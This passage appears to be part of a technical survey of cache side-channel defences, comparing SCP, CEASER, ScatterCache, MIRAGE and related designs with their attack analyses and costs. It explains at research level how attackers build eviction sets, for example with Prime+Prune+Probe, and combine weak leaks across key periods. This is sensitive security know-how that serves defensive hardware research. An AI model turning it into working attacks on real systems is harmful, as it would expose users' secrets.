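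In June 2026, Ramkrishnan and colleagues proposed Secure and Coherent Partitioning (SCP), which divides the LLC's tags among domains by ways but lets all domains share one pool of data. Each tag points to a slot in that pool, so two domains can have their own tags for a line while the LLC keeps only one copy of the line's data. MIRAGE, a randomized cache, also separates tags from data.

When a domain reads a line, the LLC does the following:

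1. It searches the domain's own tags. If it finds the line, it follows the pointer and returns the data.
2. Otherwise, it searches the other domains' tags. If one of them has the line, it gives the reader a new tag that points to the same slot. It then delays its reply until a read from memory would have finished.
3. If no domain has the line, it loads the data from memory into a free slot.

The delay in step 2 is meant to stop Flush+Reload by making a domain's first read of a line take equally long whether or not another domain has cached the line. Later reads are fast because the reader then has its own tag.

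Each slot also stores a count of the tags that point to it. When a domain evicts a tag, the count falls by one, and the slot becomes free only when the count reaches zero. The cache has as many slots as tags, so there is always room for new data, and one domain can't push out another's lines by filling the pool.

Because A and B share one data slot, B no longer has an outdated copy in the LLC after A writes. But writes can still leak information through the private caches. Writing to a line takes longer when another core holds a copy, because the hardware must first remove that copy. An attacker can time its own writes to learn whether the victim has used the line.

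SCP prevents this with write-through, which sends every write to a shared page directly to the LLC, so that all writes follow the same path. The operating system can turn write-through on permanently for a page, let the hardware turn it on once the page has leaked a set number of times within a millisecond, or leave it off and accept the leak.

Ramkrishnan and colleagues tested these defences in gem5, a processor simulator. The table shows how much the attacker's average access time changed, in cycles, when the victim was active.

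| Design | Prime+Probe | Flush+Reload | Line that both domains write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache | 48 | 81 | 49 |
| DAWG | 0 | 0 | not allowed |
| SCP with write-through | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Prime+Probe result is what separate tags should produce. The Flush+Reload test was less demanding, because every read took exactly 200 cycles under SCP. Real memory reads vary in duration, and an attacker might be able to distinguish them from a fixed delay. The evidence on shared writes is also incomplete, because Ramkrishnan and colleagues built write-through into a second simulator model but left direct measurements of the attacker's timing in that model for later work.

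SCP adds 2.8% to the LLC's storage, mostly for the pointers, compared with 0.2% for DAWG. On the SPEC programs, its speed was within 0.3% of DAWG's, so it loses about as much speed to partitioning as DAWG does. These programs share no data between domains, so the result shows only that SCP's extra hardware barely slows programs that don't use it. SCP still divides its tags by ways, which limits the number of domains as in DAWG.

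Without write-through, tests in which two domains shared data ran within 2% of the speed of an ordinary cache. Write-through reduced the instructions completed per cycle by 11.7% when two programs kept writing to the same page, and by 23.2% when one program passed data to another through a queue. These were stress tests, and Ramkrishnan and colleagues expect most software to lose much less because it uses shared writeable memory mainly for coordination. They cite their earlier work, in which another coherent design slowed browsers and other programs that share heavily by less than 5%, but they did not run those programs on SCP.

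## ScatterCache: randomizing where each line is placed

A randomized cache lets every domain use all of its space, so it avoids the drawbacks of dividing the cache. The domains still evict one another's lines, but an attacker has to find out by trial and error which of its addresses compete with the victim's.

### CEASER: encrypting the address

Qureshi's 2018 paper *CEASER* proposed encrypting each address before the LLC uses it. Without encryption, line number 15,625 in the 2 MB cache from the earlier examples shares set 1,289 with every line a multiple of 128 KB away. CEASER encrypts the line number into another number of the same length and takes the set from the result, so lines 128 KB apart end up in unrelated sets. Because the encryption is reversible, the cache can decrypt the address of a modified line when evicting it and write the line back to the right place in memory. The rest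 of the processor keeps using ordinary addresses, and the operating system needs no changes.

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from finding collisions by timing, because two addresses that share a set keep sharing it until the key changes. Qureshi estimated that an attacker could find an eviction set in an 8 MB cache in 22 seconds.

CEASER therefore keeps replacing its key. The hardware works through the cache one set at a time, moving each line to the set that the next key assigns it. On every access, it first computes the set under the current key. If it has already moved that set's lines, it uses the next key instead. After the last set, the next key becomes the current one and the process starts again. CEASER moves one line for every 100 accesses, so the 2 MB cache would have a completely new layout after about 3.3 million accesses. Qureshi estimated that, at this rate, an attack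 on the 8 MB cache would take over 100 years. In simulations, CEASER slowed programs by 1.1% on average.

The estimate of 100 years assumed an older method of finding eviction sets. Vila and colleagues' group-testing method is much faster, and *New Attacks and Defense for Encrypted-Address Cache* (Qureshi, 2019) describes a similar one. With this method, an attack on CEASER would succeed in under a second. To restore the protection, CEASER would have to move 35 lines for every 100 accesses, which slowed programs by 6%. Attacks that exploit common replacement policies were faster still, and CEASER would have to move several lines on every access to resist them.

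### CEASER-S: more than one place for each line

CEASER-S makes eviction sets harder to find, so the cache can keep moving lines at the original slow rate. It divides the ways into groups, or skews, and gives each group its own key. With two groups of eight ways, line 15,625 might belong in set 311 of one group and set 1,874 of the other. The cache checks both sets on every read. On a miss, it picks one group at random and places the line there.

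If an attacker's line collides with the victim's in only one group, the cache will often place it in the other, where it does not affect the victim's line. To evict the victim's line reliably, the attacker needs addresses that collide with it in both groups. In the 2 MB cache, only about 1 address in 4.2 million (2,048²) does. Qureshi estimated that an attacker working on a 1 MB section of the cache would succeed for about one millisecond every 18 years. The average slowdown was 0.7% with two groups and 2% with eight.

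This calculation ignores addresses that collide in only one group. These addresses are less reliable but far more common, and an attacker can compensate by using many of them. The security analysis of ScatterCache deals mainly with such partial collisions.

### How ScatterCache handles a memory access

*Scattercache* (Werner, Unterluggauer and colleagues, 2019) gives every way its own index, so each group contains a single way. Placement also depends on which security domain is reading. An index derivation function (IDF) takes the address, the secret key and a domain identifier, and returns one candidate slot in each way.

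In the 2 MB example, each of the 16 ways has 2,048 slots. When a program reads line 15,625, the cache does the following:

1. It puts the line number, the key and the program's domain identifier through the index derivation function. The result is 16 numbers from 0 to 2,047, one for each way.
2. It checks the matching slot in every way at once. These might be slot 702 in way 0, slot 1,955 in way 1, slot 38 in way 2 and so on.
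3. If one of the 16 tags matches, the read is a hit.
4. If none matches, it loads the line from memory, picks a way at random and puts the line in that way's candidate slot, evicting whatever was there.

The same inputs always give the same 16 slots, so the cache can find the line again even though it chose among them at random. Because the choice is random, the cache also has no replacement bits to leak.

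In a conventional cache, lines that compete in one way compete in all of them, but in ScatterCache, line 15,625 competes with one group of lines for its slot in way 0 and a different group in way 1. The table compares the designs for the 2 MB cache.

| Design | Indexes per line | Chance that two lines have exactly the same candidate slots | Key changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cache | 1 | 1 in 2,048 | no key |
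| CEASER | 1 | 1 in 2,048 | continuous |
| CEASER-S, two groups | 2 | 1 in 4.2 million | continuous |
| ScatterCache | 16 | 1 in 2¹⁷⁶ | at start-up, then optional |

Werner and colleagues also considered letting a line's 16 slots lie anywhere in the cache. That would allow even more combinations, but the hardware would need a single large memory that it could read in 16 places at once. The function might also return the same slot twice, leaving some addresses with fewer than 16 slots. With one slot per way, the cache can use 16 smaller, ordinary memories.

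The hardware generates a new key each time the machine starts, and no software can read or set it. To change the key while the machine runs, the hardware must first write all modified lines back to memory, because it could not find them under the new key. Werner and colleagues expected attacks to be so slow that an occasional flush and key change would be enough. They doubted that gradual remapping like CEASER's would justify the extra hardware.

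### Two versions of the index function

The index function has to be fast, because the cache cannot start searching until it has the result. It also has to be unpredictable, and CEASER's encryption was not. Bodduna, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Brutus*, showed in 2020 that each bit of CEASER's encrypted address is a simple sum of some address bits and some key bits, in which only odd or even matters. The address and the key therefore contribute separately:

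set = (part from the address) XOR (part from the key)

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If two addresses have the same address part, they share a set under every key, because a new key moves both to the same new set. An attacker who has found an eviction set can therefore keep using it, however often the key changes. The same flaw would undermine CEASER-S if both groups used the same circuit, because lines that collided in one group would also collide in the other.

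Werner and colleagues instead recommend building the function from established fast ciphers, such as QARMA and PRINCE, and describe two ways to do it.

The hashing version, SCv1, scrambles the whole line number together with the domain identifier and takes the indexes from the result. The 2 MB cache needs 16 indexes of 11 bits each, or 176 bits, which requires three copies of a cipher with 64-bit output. The cache cannot recover the original address from a slot, so it stores the address's set-index bits alongside the tag. This adds less than 5% to the storage for each line.

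The permutation version, SCv2, uses the tag and the set bits separately. For each way, the tag, the domain identifier and the way's number select a reordering of the numbers 0 to 2,047. The hardware applies this reordering to the line's set bits to get the slot. A reordering gives each number a different position, so two lines with the same tag never map to the same slot. In the 2 MB cache, the lines with a given tag form a continuous 128 KB block of memory, so this prevents conflicts between neighbouring data within a block, which programs often use together.

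With SCv1, neighbouring lines can collide by chance. If each of the 2,048 lines in such a block has a random slot in one way, about 37% of that way's slots are assigned no line from the block, while others are assigned several. The other 15 ways mostly compensate, because lines that collide in one way rarely collide in the rest. The two versions performed almost identically in Werner and colleagues' simulations.

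SCv2 might make eviction sets up to twice as easy to find, because an attacker who has found one colliding line in a block can skip the rest of the block for that way. Werner and colleagues therefore based their security analysis on SCv1. SCv2 also needs a cipher that works on very short numbers. None of the right length was available, so they simulated SCv2 with a makeshift construction that they advise against using in a real cache.

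Canale, Güneysu and colleagues (2023) later designed SCARF, the first cipher specifically for randomized caches. It encrypts a 10-bit index and uses the tag as a second input, much as SCv2 requires, although the 2 MB example would need an 11-bit version. In a 15-nanometre chip process, SCARF took 306 picoseconds, compared with 564 for QARMA and 628 for PRINCE.

SCARF could be this simple because an attacker never sees an encrypted index and learns only whether two addresses collide. Flórez-Gutiérrez, Lambooij and colleagues (2025) found a way to recover its key in about 2⁷⁶ steps, fewer than the 2⁸⁰ its designers claimed an attack would need. However, their attack assumes the attacker has more information than a cache reveals. Using only collisions, they could distinguish a six-round version from a random function, but did not break the full eight-round cipher.

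### Shared pages and the domain identifier

Two domains that read the same library line use the same address and key but different identifiers, so the index function gives them different slots. Each domain therefore caches its own copy, as in DAWG, which blocks Flush+Reload on read-only pages. Randomization alone would not block the attack, because in CEASER-S both programs find the line in the same place, so Qureshi suggests adding a domain identifier.

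The separation has a small gap. For about 1 line in 128, the two domains map the line to the same slot in one of the 16 ways, and the victim's copy is in that way 1 time in 16. The tag described by Werner and colleagues contains only address bits, so the attacker's read could then hit the victim's copy. Adding the domain identifier to the tag would close this gap.

Programs that write to the same page must use the same identifier for it, so they share one up-to-date copy. This lets ScatterCache support shared writable memory, which DAWG does not allow between domains. But a program with access to such a page can still evict a line from it and time the reload. Werner and colleagues advise programs to use these pages only for passing data, not for sensitive computation. They also recommend reserving flush instructions for the operating system, as recent ARM processors allow. An attacker would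 then have to evict the line by filling its slots, which is much slower.

### What the operating system must do

The operating system decides what counts as a domain, which might be a program, a container or a whole virtual machine. Werner and colleagues suggest storing this choice in the page table, where the operating system already records how the processor may use each page. In the simplest version, one bit per page shows whether to use the kernel's identifier or the running program's. The operating system updates the program's identifier whenever it switches programs.

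It also has three duties that keep data correct:

- When it copies data to or from a program, it must use the identifier under which the program cached that data.
- Before it gives a page to another domain, it must write the page's modified lines back to memory, because the cache would not find them under the new identifier.
- It must give every program that uses a shared writable page the same identifier for that page.

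The operating system does not have to divide the cache among domains or decide how much each one gets. The number of domains depends on the length of the identifier, so a 16-way cache can have far more than 16 domains.

Older operating systems would still run on ScatterCache, with every program using the same identifier. The random placement would make Prime+Probe harder, but Flush+Reload would work as before wherever programs share memory and can flush it.

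### The chance of evicting a chosen line

Suppose an attacker wants to evict one of the victim's lines, the target, from the 2 MB cache. In any one way, a random address has the same slot as the target 1 time in 2,048. The chance that it shares a slot in at least one of the 16 ways is

1 − (2,047/2,048)¹⁶ ≈ 16/2,048 = 1/128.

Nearly all of these addresses share exactly one slot with the target. Reading such a line evicts the target only if the target is stored in the way where the two lines collide and the cache chooses that same way for the attacker's line. Each condition has a 1/16 chance of being met, so the chance that one read evicts the target is 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256.

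If the attacker reads *k* such lines, the chance of evicting the target is

1 − (255/256)ᵏ.

In a conventional cache that replaces the least recently used line, sixteen lines would always be enough to evict the victim's line, but in ScatterCache they are enough only 6% of the time. The attacker needs about 177 lines for a 50% chance and about 1,177 for a 99% chance.

An attacker could skip the search for colliding lines and read random addresses. The cache has 32,768 slots, so each read would evict the target with a chance of 1 in 32,768 (1/128 × 1/256). A 99% chance of evicting it would take about 151,000 reads. By then the attacker would have replaced nearly everything in the cache and would learn little about the target in particular from a later miss. To watch one line, the attacker therefore has to identify the addresses that collide with it.

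The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The index function behaves like a truly random one, and the cache chooses ways at random.
- The key and both domain identifiers stay the same throughout.
- None of the attacker's lines is in the cache at the start, because a line that is already there produces a hit and evicts nothing.
- No other program adds or removes lines during the attack.

The formula that Werner and colleagues use gives 1,142 lines for this cache instead of 1,177, because it assumes that the colliding lines are spread evenly over the 16 ways. For their main example, a smaller cache with 8 ways and 16,384 lines, they calculate about 275.

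### How long the search would take

The attacker cannot see which addresses collide with the target, so it has to test them. In Werner and colleagues' analysis, the attacker reads a candidate line, waits for the victim to read the target, and then times another read of the candidate. If that read is slow, the target has evicted the candidate, so the two lines share a slot.

An attacker who tests random candidates will rarely see this happen. The target is usually still in the cache from the previous test, so the victim's next read is a hit and evicts nothing. The candidate therefore has to evict the target first, which has a probability of 1/(16 × 2,048). The cache must then put the target back into the same way, which has a probability of 1/16. On average, one test in 16² × 2,048, or 524,288, reveals a colliding line. Finding 1,142 of them in the 2 MB cache would take about 600 million reads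 by the victim.

For the 8-way cache, the same formula gives 8² × 2,048 × 275, or about 36 million. Werner and colleagues round this to 2²⁵, or 33.5 million. Their figure for a conventional cache is less than 103, so ScatterCache is about 325,000 times harder to attack.

Werner and colleagues estimate that the search would take at least 38 hours against a program that encrypts with AES. This assumes an idle machine and a program that makes only one memory access per encryption, whereas a real table-based version makes 160 table reads plus other accesses. The attacker would detect collisions with all of these and could not tell which access caused which collision. They tried a real attack with even slight noise and did not succeed.

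An attacker who completed the search would still get an unreliable signal. The target can return to any of the 16 ways, so a single round of Prime+Probe detects the victim's read at most 1 time in 16. Detecting it with 99% probability would take 72 rounds, and the attacker would have to evict the target before each one. In an 8-way cache, it would take 35 rounds.

An attacker trying to learn a neural network's architecture can send more requests and combine the results, but a user's private prompt may pass through the service only once. Werner and colleagues consider one-time events essentially impossible to detect.

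These estimates are for one particular attack, not a lower bound for all attacks. Purnal and Verbauwhede's *Advanced profiling for probabilistic Prime+Probe attacks and covert channels in ScatterCache* (2019) appeared in the same month as the design. It kept the design's assumptions but tested many candidates at once, which reduced the victim reads needed from about 2²⁵ to under 2¹⁰.

### Simulated performance

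Werner and colleagues compared hit rates in a simulated ARM processor with a 512 KB shared cache. ScatterCache performed almost exactly like a conventional cache that also evicts lines at random. On GAP, a set of graph-analysis programs, a cache that evicts the least recently used line had a hit rate 4 percentage points higher on average. The loss therefore comes from random replacement rather than from scattering the lines.

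Scattering helped programs that read memory at regular intervals. If a program reads every fourth line, it uses only a quarter of the sets in a conventional cache. ScatterCache spreads the same lines over all its slots. Its hit rate was about 30% on scimark2, a benchmark of scientific calculations, compared with 20% for the conventional designs. Most of the difference came from a program that computes Fourier transforms.

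Another simulation ran 250-million-instruction segments of SPEC CPU2017 programs on a cache with the same dimensions as the 2 MB example. ScatterCache's average hit rate was 0.04 percentage points higher than with conventional random replacement. Evicting the least recently used line raised the average hit rate by 0.37 points. Both differences are small compared with the variation between programs.

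These results exclude the time to compute the indexes. When Werner and colleagues added up to five cycles to each access, the GAP programs slowed by less than 2%. They expect designers to hide much of the delay by starting the calculation while the processor is still searching its private caches. They also estimate that the index function for the 512 KB cache needs fewer than 50,000 logic gates, which would occupy about 1% of the area of a 1 MB cache's memory.

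The ARM simulations ran one program at a time, so they do not show how programs competing for a randomized cache affect each other. Werner and colleagues did not build the design in hardware, but Wang and colleagues have since done so. Their processor with a 2 MB, 16-way ScatterCache kept 98.9% of its original clock speed.

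## How randomized caches were attacked and redesigned

A randomized cache keeps the same hidden mapping until its key changes, so an attacker can learn the mapping piece by piece from which lines evict each other. The designers of CEASER-S and ScatterCache knew this but expected the search for such lines to take far too long. Within two years, three research groups showed that the designers had greatly overestimated the search time.

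### Partial collisions are enough

Qureshi's analysis of CEASER-S ignored lines that collide with the target in only one group of ways. In 2021, Purnal, Giner and colleagues, in *Systematic Analysis of Randomization-based Protected Cache Architectures*, worked out what an attacker could do with them. Suppose it has *g* such lines, spread evenly over the *P* groups of a cache with *w* ways and random eviction. The chance that reading them all evicts the target is

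1 − (1 − 1/*w*)^(*g*/*P*).

The table applies this to a cache with 2,048 sets of 16 ways, like the 2 MB example.

| Groups | Chance that a random line collides in every group | Partly colliding lines needed for a 90% chance of eviction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4.2 million | 72 |
| 4 | 1 in 18 trillion | 144 |
| 16 | 1 in 2¹⁷⁶ | 576 |

Increasing the number of groups from 2 to 16 makes full collisions practically impossible to find, but the attacker needs only eight times as many partial collisions. Werner and colleagues had already accounted for partial collisions in ScatterCache, but they assumed an attacker who tested only one line at a time.

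### Prime+Prune+Probe

Purnal and colleagues' method, Prime+Prune+Probe, tests thousands of lines at once. Each round has four steps:

1. **Prime.** The attacker reads a large group of its own lines.
2. **Prune.** Some of these lines push each other out, so the attacker rereads the group, dropping lines if necessary, until all the remaining lines are in the cache together.
3. The victim reads the target.
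4. **Probe.** The attacker times another read of each line. If one is slow, the target has pushed it out, so the two share a slot.

Without pruning, the attacker could not tell whether the victim or one of its own lines had caused a miss.

In the 2 MB cache, suppose the attacker's lines fill half of the 32,768 slots after pruning, and the target is not in the cache. When the victim reads the target, it has a 1 in 2 chance of pushing out one of the attacker's lines. With a single test line, the chance would be 1 in 32,768. At 1 in 2, finding the 1,142 lines in Werner and colleagues' formula would take about 2,300 victim reads, compared with about 600 million by their method. The attacker also has to make tens of thousands of its own reads in every round and evict the target between rounds. But it can read its own memory as often as it likes, whereas it may have to wait for the victim to read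 the target.

Purnal and colleagues simulated the search on an 8 MB cache with 16 ways, which holds 131,072 lines. Against CEASER-S with two groups, the search took about 42 million accesses on average, or 320 per line, to build a set that evicts the target 90% of the time. Earlier methods would have succeeded about once every 68 years. The designers had proposed changing the key after 100, 200 or 1,000 accesses per line. At 1,000, the attacker would typically have 68% of the period left to use the eviction set. At 100 or 200, the key would usually change before the search finished, though with a much smaller safety margin than the designers had calculated. Against ScatterCache, the method needed about a thousandth of the accesses that Werner and colleagues' search would take.

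These simulations assumed an otherwise idle machine and a single target access that the attacker could pick out. Purnal and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. When unrelated accesses occurred at up to half the rate of the attacker's own, the effort of the search rose roughly in proportion to the noise. They also attacked a table-based AES program, which makes many accesses during each encryption. The simulated cache had eight slices, each with the dimensions of the 2 MB example and a separate index for every way, as in ScatterCache. The attack used about 157,000 encryptions to recover nearly all of the 64 key bits it targeted, half of the full AES key. They estimated that this would take about seven minutes on real hardware if the cache's own key stayed the same throughout. Werner and colleagues had estimated at least 38 hours for AES under easier conditions.

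### Settling for a weaker eviction set

An attacker can also save time by accepting an eviction set that often fails. Song, Li and colleagues, in *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks!* (2021), simulated a 1 MB cache with 1,024 sets of 16 ways. For CEASER-S with two groups, a set of 39 partly colliding lines evicts the target 80% of the time, and a set of 25 does so 30% of the time. They found a 25-line set in as few as 350,000 LLC accesses. If the key changes at the recommended rate, after 100 accesses per cache line, it lasts for 1.6 million accesses, which is enough to find the 39-line set too.

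With eight groups and no key changes, as in an eight-way ScatterCache, finding an eviction set that works 30% of the time took about 1.1 million evictions. Werner and colleagues had estimated 33.5 million for a set that works 99% of the time. They also assumed that the attacker must fill the cache with other data before reusing the set, because the set's lines may still be in slots where they don't conflict with the victim's data. Song and colleagues point out that the attacker can flush those lines instead, which Intel processors allow ordinary programs to do.

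Song and colleagues tested under conditions that favoured the attacker, who could make the victim perform a single memory access while nothing else ran. Their fastest search also timed reads of the target itself. A similar search using Prime+Prune+Probe, which monitors only the attacker's own lines, took 5 to 20 million accesses on the same two-group cache. That is longer than the recommended key period, which agrees with Purnal and colleagues' finding that CEASER-S usually resists attack when its key changes every 100 accesses per line. They also included the 30% rate as a stress test and did not claim that such a set would be useful in practice.

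### Leaks that add up across keys

*CaSA* (Bourgeat, Drean and colleagues, 2020) shows why even a weak eviction set can be useful. Earlier studies had measured only the search for an eviction set. *CaSA* calculates how much work a whole attack takes, including the repeated observations an attacker needs to decide whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.

Suppose the attacker sees an eviction in 30% of its observations when the bit is 0 and in 40% when it is 1. It can guess the bit by checking which figure its average is closer to. *CaSA* uses a standard bound on the chance of error after *N* observations:

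error ≤ e^(−2δ²*N*), where δ is half the difference between the two rates.

Here δ is 0.05, so about 920 observations reduce the error to 1%. If the rates differed by only 5 percentage points, the attacker would need four times as many. A weaker eviction set therefore requires more observations but leaves more time to make them.

The attacker can combine observations from several key periods. After each key change, the attacker builds a new set, about as good as the last, and adds the new observations to the old. Bourgeat and colleagues tested this on a simulated 1 MB, 16-way cache that changed its key every 100 accesses per line. The attacker tried to tell whether an RSA program was squaring or multiplying, which reveals a bit of the secret key. With a separate index for each way, the attacker needed at most 29 key periods to decide with a 1% error rate, and did best by spending 40% of each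 period on the search. With two ways per index, the attacker needed up to 241 periods. An attacker who could flush its own lines finished within a single period in both cases.

*CaSA* shows that an attack can continue after the key changes if it targets a secret that the victim uses repeatedly, such as a network's architecture. Designers had assumed that an attack must finish before the key changes.

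### Changing the key faster

Designers can respond by changing the key more often. For the 8 MB version of ScatterCache, Purnal and colleagues calculated how often the key would have to change to resist an idealized attacker, more capable than any known one. If the key changed every 40 accesses per line, this attacker could build a good eviction set about once every 10 seconds. Changing it every 9 accesses per line would reduce that to about once every two years.

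Frequent key changes reduce performance because moving a line to its new slot often evicts the line already there. In Song and colleagues' simulations, each key change evicted 40% to 50% of the cache's contents.

Some estimates of the resulting slowdown are much higher than Qureshi's 6% for CEASER. In *New Attacks and Defenses for Randomized Caches*, Ramkrishnan, Zhai and colleagues (2019) found that changing keys fast enough to stop their attacks would slow programs by 20% on average and up to 50% with CEASER, and by 15% with CEASER-S. They proposed a table that assigns addresses to random sets and updates each entry when its lines leave the cache anyway, so few lines have to move. This kept the slowdown below 4%.

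Song and colleagues reduced the cost in three ways:

- **Counting evictions instead of accesses.** An attacker's search causes a miss almost every time it reaches the LLC, while ordinary programs miss much less often. A limit on evictions therefore triggers few key changes in normal use. It also closes a loophole, because a core's private caches handle many of the attacker's reads and the LLC never counts them.
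- **Moving lines in chains.** When a line's new slot is occupied, the cache moves the occupant to its own new slot instead of evicting it. This cut the loss at each key change to about 10% in CEASER.
- **Detecting attacks.** Some searches concentrate evictions on one set. The cache watches for this pattern and changes the key when it appears.

With all three, a CEASER cache that changed its key at least every 10 evictions per line had 0.007% more misses than one that never changed it. Song and colleagues measured misses, not running time, so the figure excludes any delay from encryption or from moving lines.

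Some designers of randomized caches chose key periods short enough that finding an eviction set that works even 30% of the time would take years. But the attack described by Bourgeat and colleagues can use weaker sets. It could still extract secrets when the key changed every 5 accesses per line, though with more effort. The attack failed only when the key changed about once per access to each line, which would slow programs badly.

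### Changing what the cache evicts

Other designers looked at how the cache chooses which line to evict. ScatterCache picks at random, partly because an exact least-recently-used policy is impractical. Every line has its own combination of 16 slots, so the hardware would have to track the relative age of every line in the cache.

*On The Effect of Replacement Policies on The Security of Randomized Cache Architectures* (Peters, Lapôtre and colleagues, 2023) compared five replacement policies, including approximations that hardware could implement. One gives each slot an age from 0 to 15. On a miss, the cache evicts the oldest of the 16 candidates, breaking ties at random, and then renumbers all 16 by age. Random eviction was the worst of the five for both speed and resistance to Prime+Prune+Probe. Building an eviction set took over 25 times as many accesses with VARP-64, a new policy from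 the paper, as with random eviction.

A factor of 25 is useful but small compared with the factor of a thousand that Prime+Prune+Probe gained over the earlier search. Policies that track age also store information about past accesses, and Xiong and Szefer's experiments on ordinary caches showed that such information can leak.

Two other designs try to hide the collisions themselves. *ClepsydraCache* (2021) gives every line a limited lifetime, so many slots are already empty when a new line arrives. Lines therefore evict each other less often, and the attacker cannot easily tell whether a line was evicted or expired. *Chameleon Cache* (2022) adds a small buffer to CEASER-S for lines that lose their slot. The buffer discards lines at random, so a collision no longer leads directly to an eviction. In tests, eviction sets built with Prime+Prune+Probe worked no better than random addresses, although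 a slight difference became measurable after many more experiments.

### MIRAGE: evicting from the whole cache

In *MIRAGE*, Saileshwar and Qureshi (2021) traced all the successful attacks to one feature of the earlier designs. These designs evict a line from one of a few slots determined by the new line's address, so each eviction reveals a little about that address. If the cache instead chose at random from all its lines, an eviction would reveal nothing about the address that caused it.

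A cache that can put any line in any slot normally has to search every slot on each read. MIRAGE avoids this by storing tags separately from data. A tag can go in only a few places, which keeps the search short, but it contains a pointer to a data slot that can be anywhere in the cache.

A 2 MB MIRAGE cache has 32,768 data slots, like the conventional version, but 57,344 tags, or 75% more. The tags form two groups, each with 2,048 sets of 14. When a program reads line 15,625, the cache does the following:

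1. It uses two secret keys to compute one set in each group, say set 311 and set 1,874, and checks the 28 tags in them.
2. If a tag matches, it follows the pointer to the data.
3. If none matches, it compares the number of free tags in the two sets and puts the new tag in the emptier one.
4. It picks one of the 32,768 data slots at random, evicts the line there, frees that line's tag and stores the new data in the slot.

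Each tag also includes the domain identifier, which closes the small gap in ScatterCache's protection of shared pages.

MIRAGE fails if both sets that could hold a new line are full when it arrives. The cache then has to evict a line from one of them, which reveals something about the new line's address. The design's security therefore depends on how often this happens.

### How often both sets are full

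Saileshwar and Qureshi modelled the cache as balls in bins, where each set is a bin and each line is a ball. Each new ball goes into the emptier of two randomly chosen bins, and a randomly chosen ball leaves for each one that arrives. Each bin holds 8 balls on average.

Let p(*n*) be the share of bins that hold *n* balls. In the long run, bins must grow from *n* to *n* + 1 balls as often as they shrink from *n* + 1 to *n*. For a bin with *n* balls to gain one, the other chosen bin must hold at least as many. When *n* is well above the average, bins with more than *n* balls are so rare that the other bin almost certainly holds exactly *n*, so the chance of growth is about p(*n*)². The chance that the leaving ball comes from a bin with *n* + 1 balls is p(*n* + 1) × (*n* + 1)/8. Setting the two equal gives

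p(*n* + 1) ≈ 8/(*n* + 1) × p(*n*)².

Each extra ball roughly squares an already tiny probability. About 4 bins in a billion hold 13 balls, so the share of bins holding 14 is about 8/14 × (4 × 10⁻⁹)², or roughly 10⁻¹⁷. A conflict requires both chosen bins to hold 14 balls, which squares the probability again, to about 10⁻³⁴.

The table gives the results for a 16 MB cache, assuming that a new line arrives every nanosecond.

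| Extra tags per set, beyond 8 | New lines per conflict | Time per conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 nanosecond |
| 2 | 60 | 60 nanoseconds |
| 4 | 200 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 6 (standard design) | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ years |

Choosing the emptier set is essential, because a cache that chose between the two sets at random would have a conflict every 2,600 new lines even with six extra tags. A simulation with 10 trillion balls matched the formula for up to four extra tags and produced no conflicts with five or six.

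The analysis is cautious in counting a single conflict as a failure, since known attacks need at least several hundred. But it assumes that the two index functions behave randomly and independently and that the keys stay secret. An earlier claim to have broken MIRAGE came from a simulation that violated the randomness assumption. *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) attributes the reported conflicts to a bug in the cipher implementation. MIRAGE still reveals that some line has caused an eviction, and researchers dispute how much an attacker can learn from counting evictions.

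### What MIRAGE costs

The extra tags and pointers increase the storage of a 16 MB cache, including tags, by 20%, from 17,280 KB to 20,800 KB. Saileshwar and Qureshi estimate that this takes about 22% more chip area and 4 watts more power, on chips that use 95 to 140 watts.

In simulations of 58 workloads on eight cores, MIRAGE slowed programs by 2% on average, compared with 1.7% for a two-group version of ScatterCache. The slowdown comes partly from four extra cycles on every access and partly from random eviction, which caused 2.4% more misses than evicting the least recently used line. Some programs slowed by 6% to 7%, while others ran up to 19% faster because their data was no longer concentrated in a few sets.

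A smaller version has only four extra tags per set. When both sets are full, it moves one of their tags to that tag's alternative set in the other group, which almost always has room. With up to three attempts, a conflict would happen about once in 22,000 years. The extra storage falls only to 17%, because most of it comes from the longer tags and the pointers.

Maya, a 2024 variant of MIRAGE, saves much more storage by giving less space to lines that programs don't reuse. Its designers report that it uses 2% less storage than a conventional cache and is 0.2% faster.

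### An independent check

*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared ScatterCache and MIRAGE using statistical model checking. This method runs a detailed simulation repeatedly, records whether a given property holds in each run, and calculates how confident one can be about future runs. It doesn't need a mathematical model of the cache, so it avoids the simplifications in the balls-and-bins argument.

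The researchers simulated an 8 MB, 16-way cache 20 times for each design and counted the conflicts that affected a group of target addresses. ScatterCache had many conflicts, and the number rose as targets were added. MIRAGE had none, and the researchers conclude with 95% confidence that it would continue to have none.

That conclusion is stronger than 20 runs can support. If a fraction *F* of runs contained a conflict, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be (1 − *F*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *F* is about 14%. So the test shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in seven would contain a conflict. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 298 runs without a conflict, and no feasible number could confirm a rate of one in 10³⁴. The researchers also used the simulation model released with MIRAGE, so any mistakes in it would affect their results too. Their test makes a gross error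 in the original analysis less likely, but the case for MIRAGE still depends mainly on the mathematics.

### Which claims have held

*SoK* (Bhatla, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 randomized designs and studied their main features separately and in combination. For some of these designs, the table shows whether the review found that they stop collision-based attacks and what costs their designers reported.

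| Design | Slowdown | Extra storage | Stops collision-based attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEASER | 1.1% | none | no |
| CEASER-S | 0.7% | none | no |
| ScatterCache | 2% | 5% | no |
| ClepsydraCache | 1.38% | under 8% | yes |
| Chameleon Cache | under 1% | under 0.1% | yes |
| MIRAGE | 2% | 20% | yes |
| Maya | −0.2% | −2% | yes |

The designs that failed relied on eviction sets being slow to find. Bhatla and colleagues also list a later version of CEASER, from Song's group, as insufficient. That version combines attack detection with moving cache lines in chains.

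They found that no single feature is enough and some help only in combination. In MIRAGE's own figures, for example, the extra tags achieve little unless the cache also chooses the emptier set. They also concluded that separating tags from data does not improve security by itself. The separation makes room for the extra free tags, which provide the protection, but it adds pointers and complexity.

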